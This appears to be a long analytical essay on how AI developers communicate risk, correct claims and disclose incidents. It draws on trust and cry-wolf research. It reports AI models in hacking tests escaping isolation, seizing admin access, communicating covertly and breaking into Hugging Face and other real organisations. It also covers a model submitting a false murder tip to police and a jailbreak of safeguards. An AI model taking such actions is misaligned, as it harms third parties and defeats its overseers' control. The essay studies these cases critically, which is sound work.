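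| What the listener observes | Chance if the developer is candid | Chance if it isn't | New belief that it is candid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain reassurance proves wrong | 10% | 40% | 27% |
| A plain reassurance holds up | 90% | 60% | 69% |
| The developer revises an estimate it gave as a range | 30% | 40% | 53% |
| The developer doesn't need to revise it | 70% | 60% | 64% |

Giving a range greatly reduces the loss of trust when the developer has to revise its estimate, but it also reduces the gain when no revision is needed (64% instead of 69%). A developer could exploit this by giving a range so wide that no result could contradict it. The listener would then learn nothing from later events, and the developer could never earn trust by being right.

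The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. Everyone in it interprets the evidence the same way, whereas the surveys on nuclear power and genetically modified food found that people interpret events according to their existing views. It makes no distinction between a trivial error and a fatal one. It also leaves out how other developers would respond. If giving ranges earned trust, companies that weren't candid would copy the practice, and it would no longer distinguish the candid ones.

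It also ignores the reason for a revision. Wegwarth and colleagues recount that Anthony Fauci, then the US president's chief medical adviser, raised his estimate of the share of people who had to be vaccinated for herd immunity (enough immunity to stop the disease spreading) from 60–70% to 85% in several steps. He later explained that his earlier figures hadn't exactly reflected what he believed, because he had considered what the public would accept. A listener who learns this has much more reason to doubt the speaker's candour than one who hears that new data changed the estimate. A developer that revises a claim should therefore say what it has learned since, and show that it didn't already know this when it made the claim. Trust probably also depends on whether the company admits a failure before somebody else exposes it.

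Finally, the model covers only honesty, not competence. If a candid developer was often wrong because its tests were poor, listeners would ideally doubt its tests without doubting its honesty. Wingen and colleagues' pilot test suggests that people don't clearly separate the two. Learning that scientists' statements had mostly proved wrong lowered people's belief in the scientists' integrity (*d* = 0.69) about as much as in their expertise (*d* = 0.63). Only 114 people took part, but the result suggests that the public may not treat a developer's error as an honest mistake.

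### When a danger warning proves too strong

In most of the corrections in these experiments, people learned that the vaccine worked less well, or had more side effects, than they had first heard. An AI developer could also have to correct a warning that overstated a danger, but none of these experiments tested that kind of correction for AI.

White and Eiser (2006) provide the closest evidence in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*. They asked people how their trust in risk managers would change after each of eight kinds of event. In each, the managers judged a situation dangerous or safe, were right or wrong, and were open or secretive about it. In one example, managers shut down a nuclear plant and warned residents, then discovered that a faulty warning system had caused a false alarm.

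That false alarm raised trust more than a correct alarm that the managers had also reported openly. Trust fell most when managers missed a real danger and hid the fact, and much less when they admitted missing it. Overall, it made no significant difference whether the managers had been right. Eiser and White call this research preliminary, and the statistics for the nuclear experiment imply only 64 participants. But they found a similar pattern for travel vaccinations, computer viruses and the licensing of new drugs.

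On this evidence, a developer that openly gave a cautious warning could gain trust even if no harm followed. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a warning of this kind. But shutting down a power plant costs money, which makes the warning behind it more credible, whereas an AI company may profit from its warning. People who already suspect the company of advertising might take a false alarm as proof.

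A false alarm at a power plant also ends quickly, when somebody finds the broken sensor, but people may never be able to tell whether an AI warning without a deadline was wrong. White and Eiser tested single events, and people may be less patient with a company that issues a warning with every new model.

In a related experiment that Eiser and White describe, people who read that a doctor had wrongly judged a situation to be safe trusted that doctor less and doctors in general somewhat less. One AI company's mistake could similarly make people doubt its competitors.

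Outside these experiments, the wording of an announcement is only one influence on trust, and probably a small one when people are living under restrictions or losing relatives. In *National health governance, science and the media*, Hanson, Luedtke and colleagues (2021) compared how Germany, Sweden and the UK handled the pandemic in 2020. They judged that only Germany communicated uncertainty explicitly during the first wave, yet all three governments lost public trust. Germany might have lost more if it had sounded certain, and the countries differed in many other ways.

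An experiment on AI warnings would be fairly easy to run. Participants would read a company's warning that its new model had a 20% chance of causing a serious cyberattack within a year, given either as a single figure or as a range from 5% to 35%. They would then learn that independent testers had put the chance at about 6%. Half of each group would also read that the company had raised billions of dollars the week after its warning. The researchers would ask participants separately about the company's honesty and competence, and whether they would take its next warning seriously.

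A study would need about 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of *d* = 0.2 from the range at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 3,100 to test whether the benefit of the range shrinks by 0.2 when the company has profited from the warning. That is nearly ten times as many as Batteux and colleagues tested, but an online survey could easily recruit that many.

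## How companies disclosed incidents in stages

The participants in those experiments only imagined the corrections, but OpenAI had to make real ones in July 2026, after models it was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The two companies explained the break-in in stages over about six weeks. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) first, on 16 July, when it didn't yet know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible, in a post that it updated on 28 and 29 July. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and summarised it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

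| Statement | What it added | What it corrected | What it left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July, Hugging Face | An AI agent system had broken in over a weekend, read some internal datasets and taken credentials. Users should replace their access tokens. | Nothing, because nobody had spoken before. | Whose model it was, and whether customer data was affected. Hugging Face didn't yet know either. |
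| 21 July, OpenAI | The attackers were OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards in a test of hacking ability. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger "pre-release model". | The idea that an unknown outsider was responsible. | The earlier warning signs, the dates of the attack, and the name of the software through which the models had escaped. |
| 28 July, OpenAI | The name of that software. The models had also used four accounts on four other services. | The "pre-release" model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. | The earlier warning signs, and when OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. |
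| 29 July, OpenAI | Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, would assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings. | Nothing. | The same as the day before. |
| 26 August, OpenAI | A dated account of warning signs going back to May. The models had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers. | The impression that OpenAI's monitoring had worked. | Why the staff who saw the first signs didn't get a stronger response. OpenAI said it was still reviewing this. |

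### What the first post implied

OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its tests ran in "a highly isolated environment" and that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". An ordinary reader would conclude that the models had beaten strong defences and that OpenAI had then caught them. The dates in the technical report give a different picture:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw models communicating without permission and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
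- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- **5 July:** While dealing with an outage, responders found that models had taken administrator control of software in the research environment. OpenAI took it offline, fixed some weaknesses and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.
- **11 to 13 July:** Models broke into Hugging Face.
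- **19 July:** An alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems started an investigation, which found the connection to Hugging Face the next day.

The security team did discover something internally, but not until six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it. The July post credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own servers, so a careful reader could work out which company had noticed the break-in first, but not that OpenAI had received several warnings beforehand.

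The phrase "highly isolated" is a little easier to defend, because the same post described how the isolation had failed. But OpenAI attributed the failure to a previously unknown flaw, without mentioning that its models had already taken over the same software two weeks before. OpenAI therefore had evidence that its controls were weaker than the post suggested. By the definition used for other announcements, this omission understated the danger. The post didn't play down the models' abilities, since OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and the hacking skills state of the art.

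Even in August, OpenAI described the missed signs in two ways. It wrote in the technical report that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary that they "should have", which, unlike "could have", admits a mistake. OpenAI's outside lawyers helped manage the response, and a lawyer expecting a lawsuit would probably prefer "could", but OpenAI hasn't explained the difference. Axios quoted the "could have" sentence under a headline harsher than either version, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

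### Which gaps came from ignorance and which from choice

OpenAI probably didn't know before 20 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. If OpenAI had known it was responsible, sending that message would have been a foolish risk, because Hugging Face could later publish it. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and told the public a day later. Slow disclosure accounts for very little of the delay, most of which came from poor detection.

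Other gaps were deliberate. OpenAI left the flawed software's name out of its first post while the vendor worked on a fix, but told readers it had reported the flaw. An attacker could have used the name, so the omission passes the same test as the withheld cryptography methods. OpenAI named the software a week later, after the vendor had fixed it.

Leaving out the 5 July incident is harder to excuse. OpenAI's security staff had investigated it, and the company reported the flaw behind it to the vendor on 6 July, so they can't have forgotten it by 21 July. Perhaps they hadn't yet worked out how the two events were related and wanted to describe only the one they were sure about. Even then, they would have chosen to leave out the fact that was most embarrassing for OpenAI. Ignorance could more easily explain the omission of the late May observation, because it came from a different team. OpenAI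 says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know that models had been communicating with each other, or didn't grasp what it meant.

The 28 July update contains a subtler gap. OpenAI wrote that no models "planned for upcoming release" had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. This was true, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, had taken part. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, took the sentence to mean that none of the models were intended for public release, even though she noted that GPT-5.6 Sol had come out that month. In a separate test on 19 July, a model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next product, regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems using keys left behind by other models. Readers learned of this in August. OpenAI stressed that the model had been trained differently from Astra and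 wasn't intended for release, but customers wondering whether Astra might behave badly would still have wanted to know about it in July.

The public evidence can't show what anyone intended. We don't know who drafted the first post, what they had read, or whether somebody removed a sentence about June. Nearly all the dates come from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike checked the main findings, but OpenAI's lawyers had retained it. METR and Redwood Research were independent, but they studied why the models misbehaved, not what executives knew. Internal messages would be better evidence, and state officials may obtain them. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states had asked it to preserve documents.

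### The demands for detail in late July

Three days after OpenAI's first post, several well-informed people said it wasn't enough. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who wanted "far more details" so that people could learn from the case. Toner also asked for more openness about how companies use AI internally. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works for a competitor, asked for a detailed transcript. He wanted to know whether the model in charge had known about the hacking and how it had justified the hacking. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, posted 13 points to investigate, including whether the two models had colluded. The security company Penligent listed eight details it said OpenAI hadn't disclosed, though the first post had at least partly covered some of them, such as why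 the models chose Hugging Face.

OpenAI replied that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report afterwards. Greg Brockman, its president, told reporters that the company was still trying to understand everything that had happened. On 24 July OpenAI gave no date for the report. It later promised to publish the report "in the coming weeks", and did so 36 days after its first post. Before the report came out, the company disclosed at Black Hat, a security conference, that the models had set up their own way of communicating.

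Hugging Face was much faster. It published a 23-page technical account 11 days after its first disclosure, with help from OpenAI. But it only had to explain what happened on its own servers over a few days, while OpenAI had to search months of training and testing. Hugging Face also had to correct its account within two days. It had listed the cloud company Modal among the systems the models got into, then clarified that they had only entered an unsecured program that one of Modal's customers was running there. A small error like that can hurt a company that did nothing wrong, so OpenAI had some reason to be careful.

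OpenAI was justified in investigating before it explained why the models had behaved as they did. But the alert of 27 June and the incident of 5 July were already in its records, so the need to investigate wasn't a good reason to withhold them. It could have published both dates in July and said it didn't yet understand their significance.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the search, which covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which a Claude model had got into a real organisation's systems. It notified the organisations on 27 July, though it had trouble reaching one of them. The two it reached hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic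 disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July.

Anthropic could probably have kept these incidents secret for some time, so its disclosure was more voluntary than OpenAI's. But Anthropic looked for them only because of a rival's scandal, and the earliest of the three dated from April.

The July post was detailed, and its explanation was fairly comforting. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the tests connected. The company concluded that this was closer to an operational failure than "a model alignment failure", because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. It also contrasted its incidents with OpenAI's, and expressed "cautious optimism" because its newest model had stopped once it realised that its target was real.

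Over the next six weeks Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, described the incidents as alignment failures as well as operational ones. On 9 September Anthropic published a full assessment and called the incidents "serious". It now thought that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers re-ran parts of the worst incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model's decision to stop "may have been a lucky outcome", because in most re-runs it kept attacking.

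| Question | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| How many incidents? | Three | Four, the earliest from January |
| How many records had Anthropic searched? | 141,006 | About 481 million |
| Why did the models attack real systems? | They believed that they were in a simulation. | Their reasoning was biased and they were reckless. |
| What did the newest model's behaviour show? | Newer models may respond better. | It may have stopped by luck, though newer models did better in simulations. |

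Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while gathering records for METR to review, which suggests that preparing for an outside reviewer can lead a company to search more thoroughly. It then searched about 3,400 times as many records as it had in July and found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic's July explanation that the models were simply confused was a mild understatement. The company had reported that one model recognised a real company's systems and kept attacking them, which doesn't fit that explanation. But because Anthropic published that fact, readers could question its conclusion. It later wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what the model believed, and attributed them to its wish to disclose quickly.

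OpenAI left out things it had on record, while Anthropic published the facts but explained them too confidently. Both took between five and six weeks to correct their accounts. Anthropic could have published just as quickly and avoided its error by writing "we don't yet know why the models continued" instead of offering an explanation. The trust experiments also support admitting doubt at the start.

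### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a different group of incidents. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that had, among other things, worked around access restrictions and submitted forms on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic said that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than those it had reported before. It didn't name the organisations because they had asked it not to and because naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. It had briefed the White House and notified each agency.

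One agency, the Philadelphia police, identified itself by announcing that a Claude model had sent a false tip to its website for unsolved murders. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported the announcement the same day. The model had claimed to remember someone matching a description near the scene. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

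"Minimal" therefore seems accurate, but the impact was minimal because of the website's spam filtering, not Anthropic's controls. If the tip had reached a detective, the police might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, and a victim's family might have heard that there was a new lead. Describing what happened tells people little about what could happen next time, which is why investigators take near misses between aircraft seriously.

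The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, a complaint that the word "minimal" doesn't address. The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, and notified the police nine days after that, on 7 October, for a total delay of 81 days. In July, Anthropic had contacted the hacked organisations within three days of finding the incidents. Nine days may be reasonable for a harmless form, especially if Anthropic was notifying several agencies together, but it hasn't explained the difference.

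The 72 days are more worrying. A developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, so a promise to disclose promptly is worth little if the developer rarely checks what its models do. Anthropic could have addressed the complaint by publishing, alongside its judgement of the impact, how long each case went undetected.

### Revealing your own bad news first

Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when someone reveals damaging information about themselves before someone else can. The research began with court trials. *The effects of stealing thunder in criminal and civil trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) found that mock jurors gave less weight to damaging evidence if the side it hurt brought it up first.

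*Stealing thunder* (Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen, 2005) tested whether this also works for organisations in a crisis. People rated a company as more credible when it disclosed its own crisis than when somebody else did, and those who found the company more credible also thought the crisis less severe. An earlier experiment, *Stormy weather* (Arpan and Pompper, 2003), found that journalists thought better of a spokesperson who volunteered bad news, but also became more interested in the story. *Is old news no news?* (Claeys, Cauberghe and Pandelaere, 2016) found that people paid less attention to later negative coverage if the company had already disclosed the problem itself.

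These experiments used invented trials and companies, and participants usually gave their opinions straight after reading. They show that a company does better by speaking first than by being exposed by someone else, but not that it does better than if it had successfully kept the secret. An executive deciding whether to disclose has to weigh that possibility too.

The benefit probably shrinks when the victim has already spoken, because an admission suggests candor mainly when the company could have kept quiet. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of all companies are candid and always report an incident, while the rest report one only if they expect to be found out. If the rest expect to be found out 10% of the time, a report raises the probability that a company is candid from 50% to 91% (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05)). If they expect it 90% of the time, the probability rises to only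 53% (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45)).

OpenAI was close to the nine-in-ten case because Hugging Face would probably have identified the attacker soon. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and told law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the story on 20 July, before the public knew whose agent it was. That same day, Hugging Face told OpenAI that its investigation had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI did well to go public within a day, but a much less candid company would have had good reason to do the same. Anthropic's July disclosure is better evidence of candour because the organisations it contacted knew nothing about what had happened.

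Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised the collaboration when he could have made things much worse for OpenAI. OpenAI included his statement in its post, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* repeated it. OpenAI wrote in its headline that the two companies had partnered "to address security incident during model evaluation". Constellation Research's *OpenAI details how its models went rogue, attacked Hugging Face* called this "somewhat laughable", since one partner's models had hacked the other. A company admitting fault invites such ridicule if its headline hides who was at fault.

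An audience that suspects a tactic may also be harder to win over. *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) found that volunteering bad news no longer helped a side once the opposing lawyer told jurors it was done to soften the effect. Critics already suspect AI companies of a similar tactic when the companies warn of danger, and OpenAI's admission also advertised how capable its models were.

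Finally, disclosure helps a company only with the facts it discloses. Readers already knew about the models' role in the attack from OpenAI's July post, but the warnings from May and June were new in August and produced more damaging headlines. Readers could also compare the August report with the July post and wonder what else OpenAI had left out. OpenAI did at least reveal the warnings itself. If a former employee or a state's lawyers had revealed them first, the July post would have looked like a cover-up. OpenAI would have reduced that risk by adding one sentence in July: "Our staff also saw warning signs in the weeks before the attack, and we are investigating why we didn't act on them."

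## Whether repeated warnings wear out, and how announcements spread

By the time OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents of July 2026, people had been hearing warnings about AI for years. The warning about GPT-2 had probably been a false alarm, and journalists were still bringing it up when Anthropic announced Mythos. Developers may have used up their credibility. Researchers call this loss of trust after false alarms the cry wolf effect, and they have tested it mostly on weather warnings.

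### Tornado warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the country to test whether false alarms lead to more deaths and injuries. Among tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's share of false alarms was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, other things being equal. The size of the effect depended on how they defined an area and how many years of false alarms they counted.

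They also found that false alarms affected casualties about as much as the length of advance warning did, and concluded that the weather service couldn't save lives either by issuing more warnings to catch more tornadoes or by issuing fewer to avoid false alarms. The effects are large, but areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that the analysis didn't capture.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in what people reported doing. They ran four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and matched the answers to each county's record of warnings. On average, respondents lived in counties where about 87% of tornado warnings had been false alarms, but they guessed about 39%. Their guesses didn't correlate with the true figure, which also didn't predict whether they reported taking shelter or other precautions.

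The surveys were large enough to rule out a big effect on what people reported. The published statistics imply that an increase of one standard deviation in false alarms would, at worst, lower the odds of taking action by about 4% in one pair of surveys and 8% in the other. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to act. When a warning turned out to be a false alarm, people mostly felt relief and gratitude, and they were no angrier than during the warning.

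Both results could be right. Someone who hesitates for two minutes and then runs to the basement would report in a survey that they took shelter, but the delay might kill them. Other research is also mixed. Lim and colleagues cite one study in which people in counties with more false alarms took fewer precautions, and another in which false alarms lowered trust in the weather service. False alarms probably do some harm, but far less than the fable suggests.

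The survey also casts doubt on the idea that developers have lost credibility by issuing repeated warnings. That idea assumes that people keep a rough count of past warnings, but people who live with tornadoes evidently don't, even though their lives may depend on it.

### Salting the roads

Unlike a survey, an experiment can control the number of false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students played the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to spend $1,000 on salting the roads. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty. Most also got advice from a computer program, which the researchers set to recommend salting at different chances of freezing.

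LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the full results. The temperature fell below freezing on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Chance of freezing at which the program advised salt | Share of its advice to salt that was a false alarm | Freezes it missed | Average trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
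| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that people made the same choices as those who got no advice. Compliance was lower when 68% of the recommendations were false alarms than when 64% were (*d* of about 0.5). LeClerc and Joslyn nevertheless called false alarms a "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). Cutting false alarms further, from 64% to 60%, made no significant difference to compliance. At the 40% setting, people trusted the forecasts most but stopped following the advice, perhaps because the advice missed 11 of the 18 freezes.

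Participants who saw the probability of freezing beside the advice made considerably better decisions (*d* of about 0.8), trusted the forecasts a little more and followed the advice more often. Telling people the probability helped more than cutting the number of false alarms. This matters for AI because developers often leave the probability out of their warnings. Anthropic gave none when it warned about Mythos, though Evan Hubinger gave one when he warned of extinction.

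The students made 60 decisions within about an hour and learned the result of each one, while the public hears a few AI warnings a year and usually doesn't learn how they turned out. Forecasters can also calculate the chance of frost from records of thousands of past nights, but no one has comparable records for AI catastrophes.

The game also shows why a careful forecaster should expect many false alarms. When a missed freeze costs five times as much as salting, salting is worth the cost whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%. Warnings issued at a 20% chance are therefore justified, even though four in five will be false alarms.

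Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) made a similar calculation for volcanoes in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*. For the Whakaari volcano in New Zealand, they assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes $20 million in losses. The average miss then costs $4 million, as much as eight false alarms. At Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, they estimated that a forecasting system would have cut losses by about 90% despite raising 40 false alarms. These simulations assume that people keep obeying the warnings, which the cry wolf effect puts in doubt.

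### Warnings without a date

A tornado warning expires within about an hour, and then everybody knows whether it was right. Most AI warnings, like the one about Mythos, have no deadline, so a critic can call them false alarms after a month, and a defender can say after ten years that they might still come true. Jacob Coxon gave a date when he wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but the word "could" makes even his warning hard to refute.

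A warning can also prevent the harm it describes. Programmers spent years fixing old software before 1 January 2000, very little broke, and many people decided the danger had been invented. If software makers fix the flaws that Mythos found and no great cyberattack follows, some people will decide that Anthropic invented the danger too.

Years without a disaster are some evidence against a warning, but they are weak evidence, and weaker still when precautions are good. Suppose a developer reports a 10% yearly chance of disaster, and you think it equally likely that the report is accurate or that it is exaggerated and the true chance is 1%. After five years without a disaster, the probability that the report was accurate falls from 50% to about 38% (0.9⁵ / (0.9⁵ + 0.99⁵)). If you also think that precautions would prevent four-fifths of disasters in either case, it falls only to about 48%.

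This protects honest developers from unfair criticism, but it also lets a company that exaggerates the danger point to its own precautions every year without ever being caught.

### Why Coxon's warning spread

The reach of Coxon's warning suggests that repeated warnings about AI are not wearing out. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts it as at least the fifth prominent safety-motivated departure or mass statement since 2023. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar message, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. Coxon's warning drew 142 million within days, although Axios described him as a "low-level" employee and he had been in the job for four months.

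The amplification framework suggests looking first at the signal. Kasperson and colleagues had already listed resignation on grounds of conscience among the events that people take as a sign of hidden trouble. Coxon also left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, and he told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This answered the usual suspicion that executives' warnings serve their financial interests, though he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Because he had stopped building AI, he also didn't have to explain why he was racing to build it, as executives do when they say it might kill everyone.

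But Leike and Sharma had resigned too, so giving up a job can't explain why Coxon's post did so much better than theirs. Three other things might explain it.

Coxon's colleague Hubinger publicly agreed with him while still working at Anthropic, and Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called the account "broadly accurate". A company's staff are among the first people to interpret a message like this, and they would normally play it down. In this case, journalists who looked to insiders to contradict Coxon found that they supported his account.

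The audience for these warnings had also changed. According to Lichtenberg, Americans were evenly split on data centres until February and March 2026, when a majority turned against them. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict data centre construction. In July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so by September warnings about uncontrollable AI described a kind of failure that had already happened.

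It may also have been partly luck. Lichtenberg draws on the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep encountering it. Each person who repeats the claim makes the next more likely to believe it. A few well-followed accounts sharing a post in its first hour could start a cascade, and the same post on another day might get little attention. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so 142 million views don't make Coxon more likely to be right than Sharma.

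Sharma's case is the most useful comparison because he left the same company only seven months earlier. His departure came just as opinion on data centres was turning, before the Hugging Face attack, and his warning that "the world is in peril" was vaguer than Coxon's claim that the labs were "gambling with our lives". Because the two cases differ in so many ways, we can't tell which difference mattered. My best guess is that the colleagues and the timing did, but only X has the data on who shared the post first.

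The evidence that the post changed minds is also limited. A view on X shows only that the post appeared on a screen, and nobody surveyed the same people before and after. Several of the politicians who responded already wanted strict rules. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed banning superintelligence, and Representative Ted Lieu was renewing a push for an AI "kill switch". Senator Ted Cruz's response is better evidence that the post had an effect, because he had been among the loudest advocates of racing China. According to Axios, he called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. These were all statements, and politicians risk much less by making a statement than by voting for a law.

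### From Mythos to the export restriction

Officials took Anthropic's warning about Mythos seriously from the first day. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. So Anthropic still had plenty of credibility with these officials, regardless of what they had heard about GPT-2.

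Two months later the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but added strong safeguards against use in hacking. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without approval, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone that night. Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

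The immediate cause was a report by Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a scheduled call with the White House on 11 June, and that officials urged him to tell Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

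Amazon's discovery seems to have been minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight tested could write the same code, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report.

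Officials didn't restrict the other models. One official told Axios that the administration didn't see them as national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. This is the best evidence that Anthropic's claims about the model's capabilities contributed to the restriction. A small hole in Fable 5's safeguards alarmed people because of the capabilities they believed lay behind it, so in the framework's terms it had high signal value.

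According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks argued that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly treat a way past the safeguards as trivial. The argument has some force, but Sacks was defending the government's decision and had been accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering since the previous October.

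Other causes had nothing to do with what Anthropic said about the model:

- **Foreign access:** Officials first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign company they believed had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off that company when asked, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).
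- **Pressure from the NSA:** The agency was urging emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan.
- **Bad relations:** Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over military use of its models. Officials also said that it refused to fix the problem Amazon had found, which a source close to the company denied.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's claims led to the restriction. The claims probably helped cause it, but they weren't enough by themselves. Officials had known about Mythos for two months without restricting it, and they didn't object when Anthropic told them Fable 5 was coming.

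It is harder to say what would have happened if Anthropic had kept quiet about Mythos. The company had been working with national security agencies, which could have judged the model for themselves, and the UK's testers had confirmed much of what Anthropic claimed. The agencies might have been just as worried without the publicity, but bank executives and foreign governments mostly learned about the model from Anthropic.

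The restriction also affected companies that hadn't been involved. An official said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would now have to go through the administration, which one person called a "de-facto licensing regime". Developers could reasonably conclude that describing a model as dangerous can lead to restrictions. That somewhat weakens the argument that such warnings are free advertising, but it also gives companies a new reason to understate what their next model can do.

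### GPT-5 and the belief that progress had stalled

Risk signals can also fade as they spread. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after a long build-up. Sam Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD, but many people were disappointed. On the first day, the software that chose which version of the model answered each question broke down, so GPT-5 seemed less capable than it was. Users also complained that OpenAI had removed an older model they liked.

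Within days, people were citing the disappointing product in arguments about the future of AI. Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong, since the leading models were all reaching similar levels. Some people who worried about AI feared that the launch would give officials a false sense of security and undo years of work on preparing for more powerful systems.

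Measurements at the time didn't show a stall. METR estimated that GPT-5 could succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The figure for o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier, was about an hour and a half. At that pace, task length would double roughly every six months, in line with the trend of previous years.

People probably missed this for two reasons. Ordinary users who want help with emails are unlikely to notice when a chatbot gets better at two-hour programming tasks. The name also led people to compare the new model with GPT-4, which had seemed astonishing in 2023. OpenAI had released several better models in between, and each had made the new one less surprising.

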